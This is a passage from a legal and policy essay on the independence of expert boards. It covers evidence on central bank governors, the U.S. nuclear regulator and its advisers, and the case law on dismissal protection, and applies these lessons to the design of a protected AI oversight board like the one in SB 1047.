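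In industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence was unrelated to inflation, but frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes of governor a year, so a typical governor lasted about 13 months, although the law set a four-year term. By a custom not written in the statute, governors there offered to resign when the government or even just the finance minister changed.

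Turnover of governors probably predicts inflation in developing countries better than the legal index does because it reflects whether governments follow their own laws. A protected term does little if the courts won't enforce it or the governor is expected to leave anyway. The index also measures removal protection poorly. Limits on lending to the government make up half of it, while rules on the governor's appointment, term, dismissal and other jobs together make up a fifth, with the dismissal rule alone counting for about a twentieth. A weak link between the index and inflation is therefore not good evidence that removal protection fails.

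Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence. Cukierman and his colleagues recognised that a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. They also found signs that turnover raised inflation and that inflation raised turnover.

Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan examined the second possibility in two papers published in 2008 and 2010, using data on governors' time in office in 137 countries since 1970. They estimated that a governor's chance of losing the job in a given year rose with inflation, political instability and elections. Some of the link between turnover and inflation therefore comes from governments blaming governors for high prices, so a simple comparison of countries will overstate the harm dismissals do.

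In a study of developing countries in the 1980s, de Haan and Willem Kooi (2000) found that turnover was related to inflation only if they included the few countries with very high inflation. Jeroen Klomp and de Haan (2010) studied more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005 and let the effect of independence differ between countries. They found a significant effect in only a minority of countries, whether they measured independence by the legal index or by turnover.

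Adam Posen offered another explanation in the 1990s. He argued that a financial sector that strongly opposes inflation secures both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the law itself may do little. If he is right, a country without such a lobby will gain little from copying the law.

Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu (2011) came closest to separating the effect of dismissing a governor from the effect of who replaces them. They recorded whether each governor left before the end of the term and whether the replacement was a government ally. Early departures were associated with higher inflation mainly when an ally took over. This fits the evidence from the vaccine and air pollution panels, where most of the change in advice seems to have come from replacing the members.

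In March 2021 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed Naci Ağbal, the third central bank governor he had removed in under two years. Ağbal had raised interest rates to 19% two days earlier. His successor began cutting them that September, when inflation was just under 20%. By October 2022 it had passed 85%. Energy prices were rising everywhere, but few other countries had inflation close to that rate.

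More recent indices measure the law in greater detail. Davide Romelli's 2022 index scores central bank laws on 42 criteria, and a 2024 update covers 155 countries over a century. It records the year of each reform, so researchers can see whether inflation changes within a country after the law does, instead of comparing different countries. But the index still measures only what the law provides, and Nixon pressured Burns even though Burns had for-cause protection. Thomas Drechsel (2024) used records of Presidents' contacts with Federal Reserve officials to estimate the effect of such pressure, and found that it raised prices persistently without a lasting gain in output.

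There is fairly good evidence that replacing governors with allies raises inflation, but weaker evidence that a protective law prevents it. California and the EU have courts that enforce such laws, so they have more in common with the industrial countries, where the legal text did predict inflation. But the original sample included only about twenty industrial countries, and they differed in many other ways.

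### Monetary policy and AI oversight

Supporters of a protected AI board can use the economists' argument almost unchanged. Lax rules bring investment and popular products before the next election, while a disaster may come years after it. Elected officials also face a commitment problem. Suppose a governor promises that no company may release a model that fails its safety audit, and a large employer's model fails a month before an election. The governor will be tempted to relax the rule. If developers expect that, they will spend less on passing the audit. A board that the governor cannot dismiss makes the promise easier to believe.

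The best reply is that central bankers have a narrower job than an AI board would. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) distinguished a central bank's freedom to choose its goals from its freedom to choose how to pursue them, and the case for independence mostly concerns the second freedom. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to aim for maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Nobody has settled how much risk from AI the public should accept in exchange for its benefits, and experts whom voters cannot remove have no special claim to make that political choice.

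It is also easier to tell when a central bank is failing than when an AI board is, because governments publish inflation figures every month. An AI board may go years without a catastrophe because its rules are good, because the models were never that dangerous, or because it was lucky. Suppose a bad board leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a good one halves it. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 90% under the bad board and 95% under the good one, so a clean record barely distinguishes them. This weakens the case for trusting a protected board, but also the case for removal at will, because a governor can't tell a good board from a bad one either.

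Knowledge about AI is less settled than knowledge about monetary policy. Hardly any economists doubt that a central bank will cause inflation if it keeps creating money to finance the government, whereas tests for dangerous AI capabilities can go out of date within a year or two. The difference is one of degree, since central banks misjudged inflation badly in the 1970s and many adopted money supply targets that they later dropped. Even so, a 14-year term would make little sense for an AI expert. A protected term of four or five years would give some security without keeping someone in office long after their expertise had gone out of date.

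Independent funding is the easiest feature of central banks to copy. The Federal Reserve earns interest on the bonds it holds and sets its own budget without needing approval from Congress. An AI board has no such income, but a legislature could let it charge developers fees, as the July 2024 draft of SB 1047 did for the proposed regulator. Because only a few large companies would pay, the law would have to fix the fees. Otherwise, the board might worry about offending the companies that fund it.

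A board that reviews AI models cannot copy the Federal Reserve's historical pedigree, because no eighteenth-century institution resembles it. Courts would probably reject a federal board that claimed the Federal Reserve's exception. Congress could not safely get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve itself, because in *Cook* the Supreme Court declined to suggest that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". A state board would not need this pedigree.

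Central banks are therefore a reasonable precedent for protecting board members who decide technical questions, but a much poorer one for protecting members who decide how much risk is acceptable. If a legislature decides which dangers matter and how much risk is too much, whether a particular test can detect such a danger is a technical question, and a governor's wishes should not affect the answer. SB 1047's board would have voted on audit rules, which are partly technical, but also on guidance about what counts as an "unreasonable" risk.

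## Nuclear regulators and their expert advisers

Nuclear safety resembles frontier AI more than monetary policy does, because a wrong technical judgement can kill people and many of those qualified to check it have worked for the industry. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time experts, reviews the design and publishes an opinion, which the commission may reject.

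### How nuclear commissioners hold office

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress came to see this as a conflict of interest and split the agency. Promotion eventually went to the Department of Energy, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, safety rules and enforcement.

The U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers* (42 U.S.C. 5841) gives the NRC five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. They serve five-year terms, one of which ends each 30 June, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The President may remove a commissioner "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which is also the wording in the Federal Trade Commission's statute. This limit on removal does not cover the position of chair, which the President can give to another commissioner at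 any time.

The statute also entitles each commissioner to all information relating to the job and sets a quorum of three. SB 1047 did neither for its board. Commissioners may not hold any other employment, so one who loses the seat loses their only job.

### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025, the White House ended Christopher Hanson's appointment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "effective immediately", in a two-line email that gave no reason. Hanson was a Democratic commissioner and former chair. According to NOTUS, no President had dismissed an NRC commissioner before, though one chair had resigned under political pressure in 2012. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that Trump first appointed Hanson in 2020 and that Hanson's second term was due to run until 2029. Hanson said the dismissal broke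 the law. A White House spokesperson replied that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

Removing Hanson let Republicans gain a majority on the commission about eighteen months earlier than the staggered terms would have allowed. Democrats had held three of the five seats, and none of their terms was due to end before mid-2027. Ho Nieh, a Republican, took Hanson's seat in December 2025, and Trump made him chair the next month. The limit of three members per party did not prevent this, because replacing one member can change the majority when the commission is split three to two.

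The dismissal also left the commission with only the three members it needed for a quorum from July until early December 2025. One more departure would have stopped it from voting.

One of those who left that summer was Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long argued for lighter regulation. She resigned, citing family reasons, but Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports a different explanation from two people with firsthand knowledge. They said she had hinted that she was leaving in protest, or to avoid being dismissed by Trump, and that she resented not becoming chair. The sources are anonymous and the motives they describe are mixed, but if they are right, the threat of dismissal affected even a commissioner who agreed with much of the President's policy.

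### Control without dismissal

The White House had other ways to direct the NRC. An executive order of February 2025 requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. If the reviewers and the NRC cannot agree on a rule, the President decides.

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went further by ordering a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. The NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff in the year after Trump returned to office in January 2025, partly through government-wide buyouts. Its top lawyer now comes from the Department of Energy, and a legal adviser from that department sits on the steering committee that proposes changes to the agency. Congress had separated the two bodies so that the promoter of nuclear power would not run its regulator.

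Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the commission makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. Two Energy Department officials said that the administration's representative at the NRC had never told commissioners how to vote. Both accounts could be true, because a commissioner who has seen a colleague fired by email may defer to the administration without being told how to vote.

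Political control did not always make the agency faster, though. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it in February 2026.

### The NRC after *Slaughter*

*Slaughter* concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, so the NRC's removal clause remains in the statute. The clause is unlikely to protect commissioners, because the NRC issues and enforces binding rules, which the Supreme Court counts as executive power. Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the NRC among the commissions likely to lose their independence, as Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), says more cautiously that such clauses may be open to challenge.

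Less than three weeks before the ruling, Nieh had defended the agency's autonomy by saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). The law professor Jud Mathews disagrees in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), and calls the NRC a "normal" executive agency with no exception for nuclear safety. He argues that accidents are now more likely unless other people make up for the loss of independence. He points out that the agency already had more work than it could easily handle, and that licence applicants had come to rely on it to find their mistakes.

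This is a reasoned forecast, but nobody can test it soon because serious reactor accidents are rare. Some safeguards remain. The NRC must still find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" before it licenses a reactor, and a court can overturn a licence that falls short. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a President cannot simply have the NRC adopt a looser reading. Mathews nevertheless doubts that judges can do much about bad engineering, since they know less about reactors than the people whose work they review. He has more hope for insurers. Federal law requires reactor operators to carry private insurance, and an insurer can charge a careless operator more regardless of the White House's views.

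### The committee that advises

The ACRS has at most 15 members, whom the commission appoints for four-year terms. They elect their own chair and receive a daily fee. The statute that created the committee does not mention removal, so the ordinary rule that whoever appoints may dismiss probably applies.

The members instead have a guaranteed part in the process. The Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. The commission can reject the committee's advice, but it must receive the report and put it on the public record, except for classified material.

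Congress added these guarantees after the AEC overruled an earlier version of the committee. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build the Enrico Fermi reactor, an experimental fast breeder, about 30 miles from Detroit. The advisers reported in June that there was too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC still issued a construction permit in August and refused to publish the report. Clinton Anderson, a senator on the committee that oversaw the AEC, was furious. In 1957 Congress wrote the ACRS into law, made its reviews compulsory and required it to publish its reports.

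Congress did not give the advisers a veto, and the Fermi project went ahead. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, partly because the AEC would have to make a fuller finding on safety before the reactor could operate. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident shows that the advisers' doubts about an untried design were reasonable, though it doesn't prove that they were right about the site.

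The committee had more success that year with ordinary reactors. Manufacturers were quickly moving from plants of about 200 megawatts to plants of more than 1,000. Engineers had assumed that a strong containment building would hold in the radioactivity whatever happened inside, but the advisers realised that if a large reactor lost its coolant, its molten core might break through. According to David Okrent, a member at the time, they drafted a letter about the danger but agreed to hold it back when the AEC offered to set up a task force.

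The task force reported in 1967 that a meltdown was unlikely but that the containment could fail. Regulators then put much more weight on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop the core from melting. The committee had no power to order this change. But a public letter from the government's own experts would have been awkward for the AEC, and the prospect of one probably helped the advisers get a serious answer.

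### Cutting the committee's work

Executive Order 14300 keeps the seats on the ACRS but reduces the committee's functions to the minimum the statute requires, as the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page notes. The commission has continued to recruit members, announcing one in January 2026 and advertising another open seat in May.

In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule to carry out the order, limiting the committee mainly to "truly novel or noteworthy" safety questions. Michael Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the change, lists the details in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). The committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend the life of existing reactors. The NRC expects 85 such applications. The committee will also stop reviewing the agency's safety research every three years, and it will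 need the commission's approval to begin general studies. The old rules let it recommend new regulations and required the commission to respond within 90 days. The new rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

The case for cutting reviews is strongest for life extensions. The NRC's own engineers have already examined those reactors, some of which have run safely for decades, and Congress never required a second review. But dropping all 85 reviews would save only about 7,400 hours, based on the NRC's estimate of 87.5 hours per application. That is a tenth of what the NRC expects to save by ending the research reviews.

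The committee's loss of the power to choose its own subjects seems more serious. The 1966 warning began with individual licence applications but led to a general question that the AEC had not asked. Under the new rule, a committee with the same worry would need the commission's permission to study it separately from an application.

Greg Halnon, the committee's chair, supports the rule and says in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that it reflects the committee's mission. He may well be sincere, since concentrating scarce experts on new designs is a sensible aim. But the commission that wrote the rule also decides whether to reappoint him, so his approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

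The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), a draft bill by Republican member of Congress Diana Harshbarger, would go much further. The committee would review a licence application only if the commission asked it to. It could propose other work but not start it. The commission would also pick the chair, and members could normally serve no more than two terms. Reports would still be public, but the commission could avoid a report it expected to be unwelcome by not requesting it.

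Secure tenure would not help the members in that case. They would keep their seats and have nothing to review.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

The AEC had a more famous set of advisers, the General Advisory Committee. The President appointed its nine members for six-year terms. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, was its first chair. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

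The eight members who met that October all advised against it. Nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb work, and trying would use up reactor capacity that could produce material for ordinary atomic weapons. They also objected on moral grounds, because a weapon with no upper limit on its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians in enormous numbers. Six members thought the United States should never build one. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to seek a pledge from other countries first.

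Truman rejected the advice. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The design made the committee's technical objections obsolete in less than two years. The moral objections still applied, but an elected President was entitled to decide the moral question himself.

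Nobody on the committee lost a seat over the advice. Oppenheimer's term ended in 1952, and he stayed on as a consultant to the AEC with access to its secrets. In late 1953, a former congressional aide alleged that he was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from classified information, and the AEC suspended his security clearance. The AEC's chair by then was Lewis Strauss, who had argued for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and disliked Oppenheimer.

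A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. One of its reasons was his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, including his lack of enthusiasm after Truman had decided to develop it. The AEC confirmed the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract expired. It dropped the argument about the bomb and relied on his character and his past association with communists. In 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, cancelled the decision, saying the AEC had broken its own rules.

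Oppenheimer's unwelcome advice was part of the case against him when he lost his clearance, and other government scientists could see that. But the advice alone doesn't explain the decision. He had also lied to security officers during the war, and Rabi, who had condemned the hydrogen bomb at least as strongly, kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chair.

The AEC could have let Oppenheimer's contract lapse, but withdrawing his clearance shut him out of secret discussions across the whole government. A rule against dismissal would not have prevented this, since he could have lost his access while keeping any seat he held. The same could happen to a member of an AI board. Evidence about whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is often classified or commercially secret, and a member who cannot see it has little to contribute. A law that limits dismissal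 should therefore apply the same grounds, and the same right of appeal, to any decision that takes away a member's access.

### The international standard and Japan

Most countries with nuclear power have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994. Article 8 requires each government to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety requirements add that the regulator should be free from political and economic pressure when it makes safety decisions.

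Neither text includes a rule on dismissal, so a government can formally comply with both while keeping the power to remove every regulator at will. The treaty also has no court. Governments report on their own systems every few years and question each other about them. This may embarrass a country, but it cannot reinstate a dismissed regulator. Other governments could fairly ask American officials why the department that promotes nuclear power helps steer the NRC's reforms.

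Japan had joined the convention long before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, yet its nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed regulators who had come to serve the companies they supervised. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

The new authority has a chair and four commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. They serve five-year terms. The prime minister may dismiss any of them for incapacity, breach of duty or misconduct, but only with parliament's consent. The law also restricts transfers of the authority's staff back to the ministries that promote nuclear energy, so that officials have less reason to please a future employer.

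These rules have faced at least one test. In February 2023 the government wanted to let reactors run for more than 60 years, and the authority approved the necessary change to its rules by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because he thought neither new science nor safety justified the change. He kept his seat until his term ended in September 2024. Two months later, although the government had been trying to bring more reactors back into service, the authority refused to let one at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first such refusal under the post-Fukushima rules.

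The government won the vote despite Ishiwatari's dissent, so his case is not strong evidence of how it would treat a commissioner who defeated its policy. The rules also let the government choose commissioners' successors. In 2014 two commissioners left at the end of short first terms, including Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whom the power companies considered strict. One replacement was a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry.

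### Nuclear power and frontier AI

Nuclear regulation is a good guide to some of the problems an AI board would face. In both fields, an accident could be catastrophic, few people outside the industry can check its calculations, and a government eager for growth is tempted to let the technology's promoters supervise its regulators.

The biggest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is licensing. A company cannot run a commercial reactor until the NRC is satisfied, so it has to hand over its data, and the advisers send their letter before the NRC decides. SB 1047's board would have voted on general rules without approving any particular model. Without a licensing system, a developer may refuse an AI adviser's request for information, or the adviser may publish a warning after millions of people are already using the model.

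Nuclear advisers can also rely on mature standards and decades of experiments on how a reactor core behaves when it loses coolant. If the ACRS finds an error in a calculation, the commission cannot easily dismiss it as a matter of opinion. Experts on AI still disagree about what their tests measure, which makes it easier for an appointing authority to replace one expert with another and say the change brings a fresh perspective.

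Reactors also change slowly. Eighteen months is a short time to review a design that may run for 60 years, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time. Limiting advisers to "novel" questions would have a different effect in AI, because nearly every frontier model raises some new question, while much of the ACRS's work has concerned familiar types of reactor. The nuclear industry of 1966 is a better comparison in this respect than today's. Companies were then building reactors several times larger than any they had run, and the advisers had to raise the alarm before anyone had a standard for measuring the danger.

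## What changes when a board can only advise

The reactor safeguards committee cannot block a licence, and its members probably have no protection from dismissal. Congress may be able to protect advisers like them even though it can no longer protect most commissioners. *Slaughter* covers officials who exercise executive power, and someone who only gives advice may not exercise any.

### The exception for bodies that investigate and inform

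The argument starts from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the first Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen four of its six voting members. The Court held that a commission chosen this way could not make rules or take anyone to court, because only properly appointed officers may do that work. But it could keep collecting records of campaign spending and publishing what it found, since Congress could have given the same job to one of its own committees.

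In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court cited this distinction to show that an office created by Congress need not have executive power. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may be "merely in aid of the legislative function of Congress". His examples of bodies without executive power were the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University, which all hold charters from Congress. These bodies are so unlike a panel of AI experts that they offer little guidance on how he would treat one.

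An earlier passage, which all six justices in the majority joined, is more useful to a drafter. It allows Congress to set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as long as Congress does not "foist" them on the President. If the power to remove officials comes from the executive power, protecting someone who has no executive power from removal takes nothing from the President. A board that only studied frontier models and published reports would bind no developer, so Congress could bar the President from removing its members unless they neglected their duties or misbehaved.

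At least one judge had already suggested something similar in December 2025, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Trump's dismissal of members of two other boards. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the old protection for commissioners might now cover only agencies with "purely advisory functions", such as the Commission on Civil Rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*. He made the remark in passing and qualified it with "maybe". Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that the Supreme Court has since refused to hear an appeal by one of the dismissed members.

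The Commission on Civil Rights is the closest existing model for a protected advisory board. It investigates discrimination and reports to the President and Congress, but it cannot enforce anything. In 1983 Ronald Reagan dismissed three of its members. Two sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to leave them in place. Before an appeals court could rule, Congress rebuilt the commission. The President now chooses four of its eight members, and congressional leaders choose the other four. All eight serve six-year terms, and the President may remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Courts have never seriously tested that removal clause.

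### Advice to Congress and advice to the President

The *Buckley* passage is about help for Congress, but many AI advisers would mainly help the executive branch. For example, an expert who advises the Commerce Department on where to set a compute threshold is not obviously helping Congress.

The strongest authority against protecting such an expert from removal is the D.C. Circuit's *Severino v. Biden* (2023), which upheld the dismissal of a council member at the Administrative Conference. The conference has no power except persuasion, but the judges still called producing advice for the President and his subordinates "a quintessential example" of a purely executive function. They noted that the Constitution lets the President demand written opinions from the heads of departments. They also considered presidential influence "completely consistent" with a wholly advisory job.

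The judges did not decide whether Congress could have protected the council's members, because the statute had not tried to. They had ordered extra briefs on the President's constitutional power but did not directly answer the question, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted at the time. In *Slaughter*, Roberts described executive power as carrying out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". This gives advisers some support, since giving advice is not acting against private parties. But he was explaining why the Federal Trade Commission has executive power, not defining the limits of that power.

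Getting information is a particular difficulty for an AI board, whose members would probably want the power to demand test results from developers. *Buckley* treats investigation as something Congress may assign to a body of its own, but *Slaughter* mentions the trade commission's investigations of businesses alongside its in-house rulings, which the opinion calls executive. A board that could compel a company to produce documents would therefore have a weaker claim to protection from removal than one that could only request them.

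The closest thing to a real test is a case about the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes and reports to the President and Congress. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, and two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their *Complaint* (2025) argues that Congress needs "candid, independent advice" to decide whether to change surveillance law, and that members who feared dismissal could not give it. In May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour. He wrote that removal at will would make members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

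The D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order on 1 July 2025 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). That October, it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The case still appears undecided. On 13 November 2026, James (2026) urged the judges to side with the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

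LeBlanc and Felten could lose without the court reaching the constitutional question. The privacy board's statute lists no grounds for removal, so they have to show that Congress implied a limit on removal. A month after Walton's ruling, a Supreme Court decision in a health insurance case made such a limit much harder to show.

### *Kennedy v. Braidwood*

The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 unpaid experts who vote on grades for preventive care, such as cancer screening and drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. An A or B means they are reasonably sure the service does more good than harm. The health department set up the task force in 1984, and for 26 years nobody had to follow its grades. Then the Affordable Care Act of 2010 left the members' work unchanged but required most health insurers to cover every service graded A or B at no cost to the patient.

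The same Act told the members to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure".

Braidwood Management, a Texas wellness business with about 70 employees, did not want to cover some of these services. It argued that members with so much power were principal officers, whom the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm. The health secretary had appointed them, so if Braidwood was right, their appointments were invalid.

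The government first argued that the members were employees, not officers. The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025) describes the reasoning: the Affordable Care Act made the members' grades binding, much as a regulation can adopt a private organisation's technical standards. The government dropped this argument on appeal, and by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides agreed that the members were officers. This is a pity for anyone designing an AI board, because laws often borrow expert standards and the argument deserved an answer from the Court.

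The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the independence clause literally. It reasoned that members could not be free from political pressure while a political appointee supervised them, so they had no supervisor and were principal officers. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the members are inferior officers because the secretary controls them in two ways.

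The secretary can remove members at will, because the secretary appoints them and no statute limits their dismissal. Kavanaugh described the effect by quoting an older case, in which the Court said that an officer's wish to avoid removal creates a "here-and-now subservience".

The secretary's other power is review. A new grade does not bind insurers for at least a year. During that year, Kavanaugh explained, the secretary can ask the members to withdraw it, dismiss those who refuse, and ask their replacements to rescind it. The secretary can also declare that a grade is not in effect, or require by regulation that the secretary approve each grade before it takes effect. ACIP's vaccine recommendations already work this way, since insurers don't have to act on them until the CDC director agrees.

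The Court read the independence clause narrowly, to mean that members should not act as agents of the universities, hospitals and professional associations they come from. Even if "independent" also covered political influence, Kavanaugh wrote, it would protect members only while they were forming a recommendation, and the secretary could still block the recommendation itself. He noted that the phrase "to the extent practicable" shows that Congress did not expect complete insulation.

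The clause also did not limit dismissal. Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to take away the power to remove at will. The Court found that Congress had done so for certain research ethics boards in the same branch of the health department. The secretary may remove their members only for neglect of duty, malfeasance or other good cause.

This is a reasonable reading of the statute, since the Fifth Circuit's reading would have invalidated the appointments. But it is awkward for supporters of the task force, because to save free preventive care, the government had to prove that a politician controls the experts who choose that care. The Court's three liberal justices joined an opinion to that effect. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary who won this power, had dismissed the whole vaccine committee less than three weeks before the ruling, and he postponed the task force's next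 meeting within two weeks after it.

SB 1047's independence clause would probably have fared a little better in a federal court. Its ban on "external influence" sounds like a rule about employers and AI companies, which is how the Court read "independent". Its ban on taking instructions is stronger, because a secretary who ordered a member to vote a certain way would be asking that member to break the law. But the secretary could still dismiss the member afterward for how they voted.

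### One board in three versions

Suppose Congress creates a federal copy of the SB 1047 board. The Commerce Department writes audit rules for frontier developers, and nine experts, removable only for neglect or misconduct, have some say over those rules. The experts think every audit should test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The commerce secretary thinks the test costs too much. The law governing the experts' appointment and tenure depends on how much power they have over the final rule.

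| Board's power | Are members officers? | Who must appoint them? | Would protection from removal survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules need its approval | Yes, probably principal officers | The President, with the Senate's consent | Probably not |
| Its recommendations take effect unless the secretary overrules them | Yes, probably inferior officers | The President, alone or with the Senate's consent, a department head or a court, as Congress chooses | Uncertain |
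| It only advises | Probably not | Anyone Congress names | Probably, if it mainly serves Congress; less clear if it advises the department |

A board with approval power can reject a draft rule that leaves the test out. But *Slaughter* probably defeats the members' protection from removal, so the President could dismiss enough of them to get the rule approved without the test.

**If recommendations take effect by default**, the board can recommend the test itself, and developers will have to run it a year later unless the secretary objects. This is the *Braidwood* arrangement with a for-cause clause added. Kavanaugh relied on both removal and review in that case, and the clause would leave only review. Review alone should be enough to make the members inferior officers. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court accepted that patent judges were inferior officers once a superior could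 review their decisions, although nobody could dismiss them at will. But if the secretary could reject a recommendation only for a few listed reasons, the members would start to look like principal officers again.

If the members were inferior officers, that would settle how they are appointed, but not whether Congress can protect them from removal. *Perkins* may still allow that protection, but *Seila Law* excludes policymakers from the *Perkins* exception. Experts who decide what an audit must contain are making policy, at least until someone overrules them.

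The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Abramowitz v. Lake* on 10 November 2026 helps a drafter only slightly. The court kept Michael Abramowitz in his job as head of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Congress had given the power to hire and fire him to a separate body, the International Broadcasting Advisory Board, which makes the final decision despite its name. Officials at the broadcaster's parent agency had tried to dismiss him without the board. The judges held that this arrangement is consistent with the President's authority because the President controls the board and the board controls Abramowitz.

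Jonathan Adler, a law professor, is sceptical in Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026). Trump removed six of the board's seven members in 2025 and their seats are still empty, so the board cannot act and nobody can dismiss Abramowitz. Adler asks what good it does the President to control a body that cannot act, and expects the government to take the case further. For an AI board, the decision suggests that Congress may choose who can dismiss a member, though it doesn't show that Congress may limit the reasons for dismissal.

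If the board can only advise, it publishes its recommendation, and the secretary can leave the test out by doing nothing. In *Braidwood* the Supreme Court wrote that before 2010 the task force's members "were not officers at all", because their recommendations bound nobody. The constitutional rules on appointing officers therefore don't apply, so Congress could copy SB 1047 closely by letting its own leaders fill four of the seats, or it could let a scientific academy choose the members. This version of the board has the best chance of keeping its for-cause clause, although the government could use *Severino* to make a respectable argument against the clause if the secretary were the board's main reader.

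An advisory board can become more than advisory, as the task force did in 2010, without a change to its own statute. Suppose a later law shields developers from negligence claims if they follow the board's latest advice on audits. A developer's opponents could argue that the members now exercise significant authority, that their appointments are invalid, and that the President may dismiss them at will. Congress could reduce this risk by adopting the advice as it stood on a particular date, because Congress would then have made the decision itself. But the law would go out of date, which is the problem expert boards are meant to solve.

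### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Many federal advisers already have some legal protection, but not tenure. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that the President or an agency sets up or uses for advice. A board that advises only Congress has the best constitutional case for secure tenure, but the Act would not cover it, so Congress would have to write similar rules into the board's own statute.

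The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work to be done. It also requires provisions to keep special interests and "the appointing authority" from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice. Few laws on expert advice address the risk from the appointing official so directly. Committees must announce their meetings in advance, open them to the public and make their papers available, with exceptions for matters such as classified information and trade secrets.

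The Act also gives agencies a good deal of control over their committees. A federal official must approve and attend each meeting, must approve its agenda, and may adjourn it. An agency that doesn't want a committee to study biological weapons can keep the subject off the agenda or let the committee's two-year charter lapse, without dismissing anyone.

Enforcement is patchy. The Act does not give anyone a right to sue, so challengers usually rely on the general statute for suits against federal agencies, which does not cover the President personally. Courts have also disagreed about whether they can judge a committee's balance. In 1989 a consumer group argued in the D.C. Circuit that a committee on food safety had no consumer advocates, and lost. One judge thought the law gave courts no standard to apply, another thought the committee was balanced enough, and the third thought it violated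 the Act.

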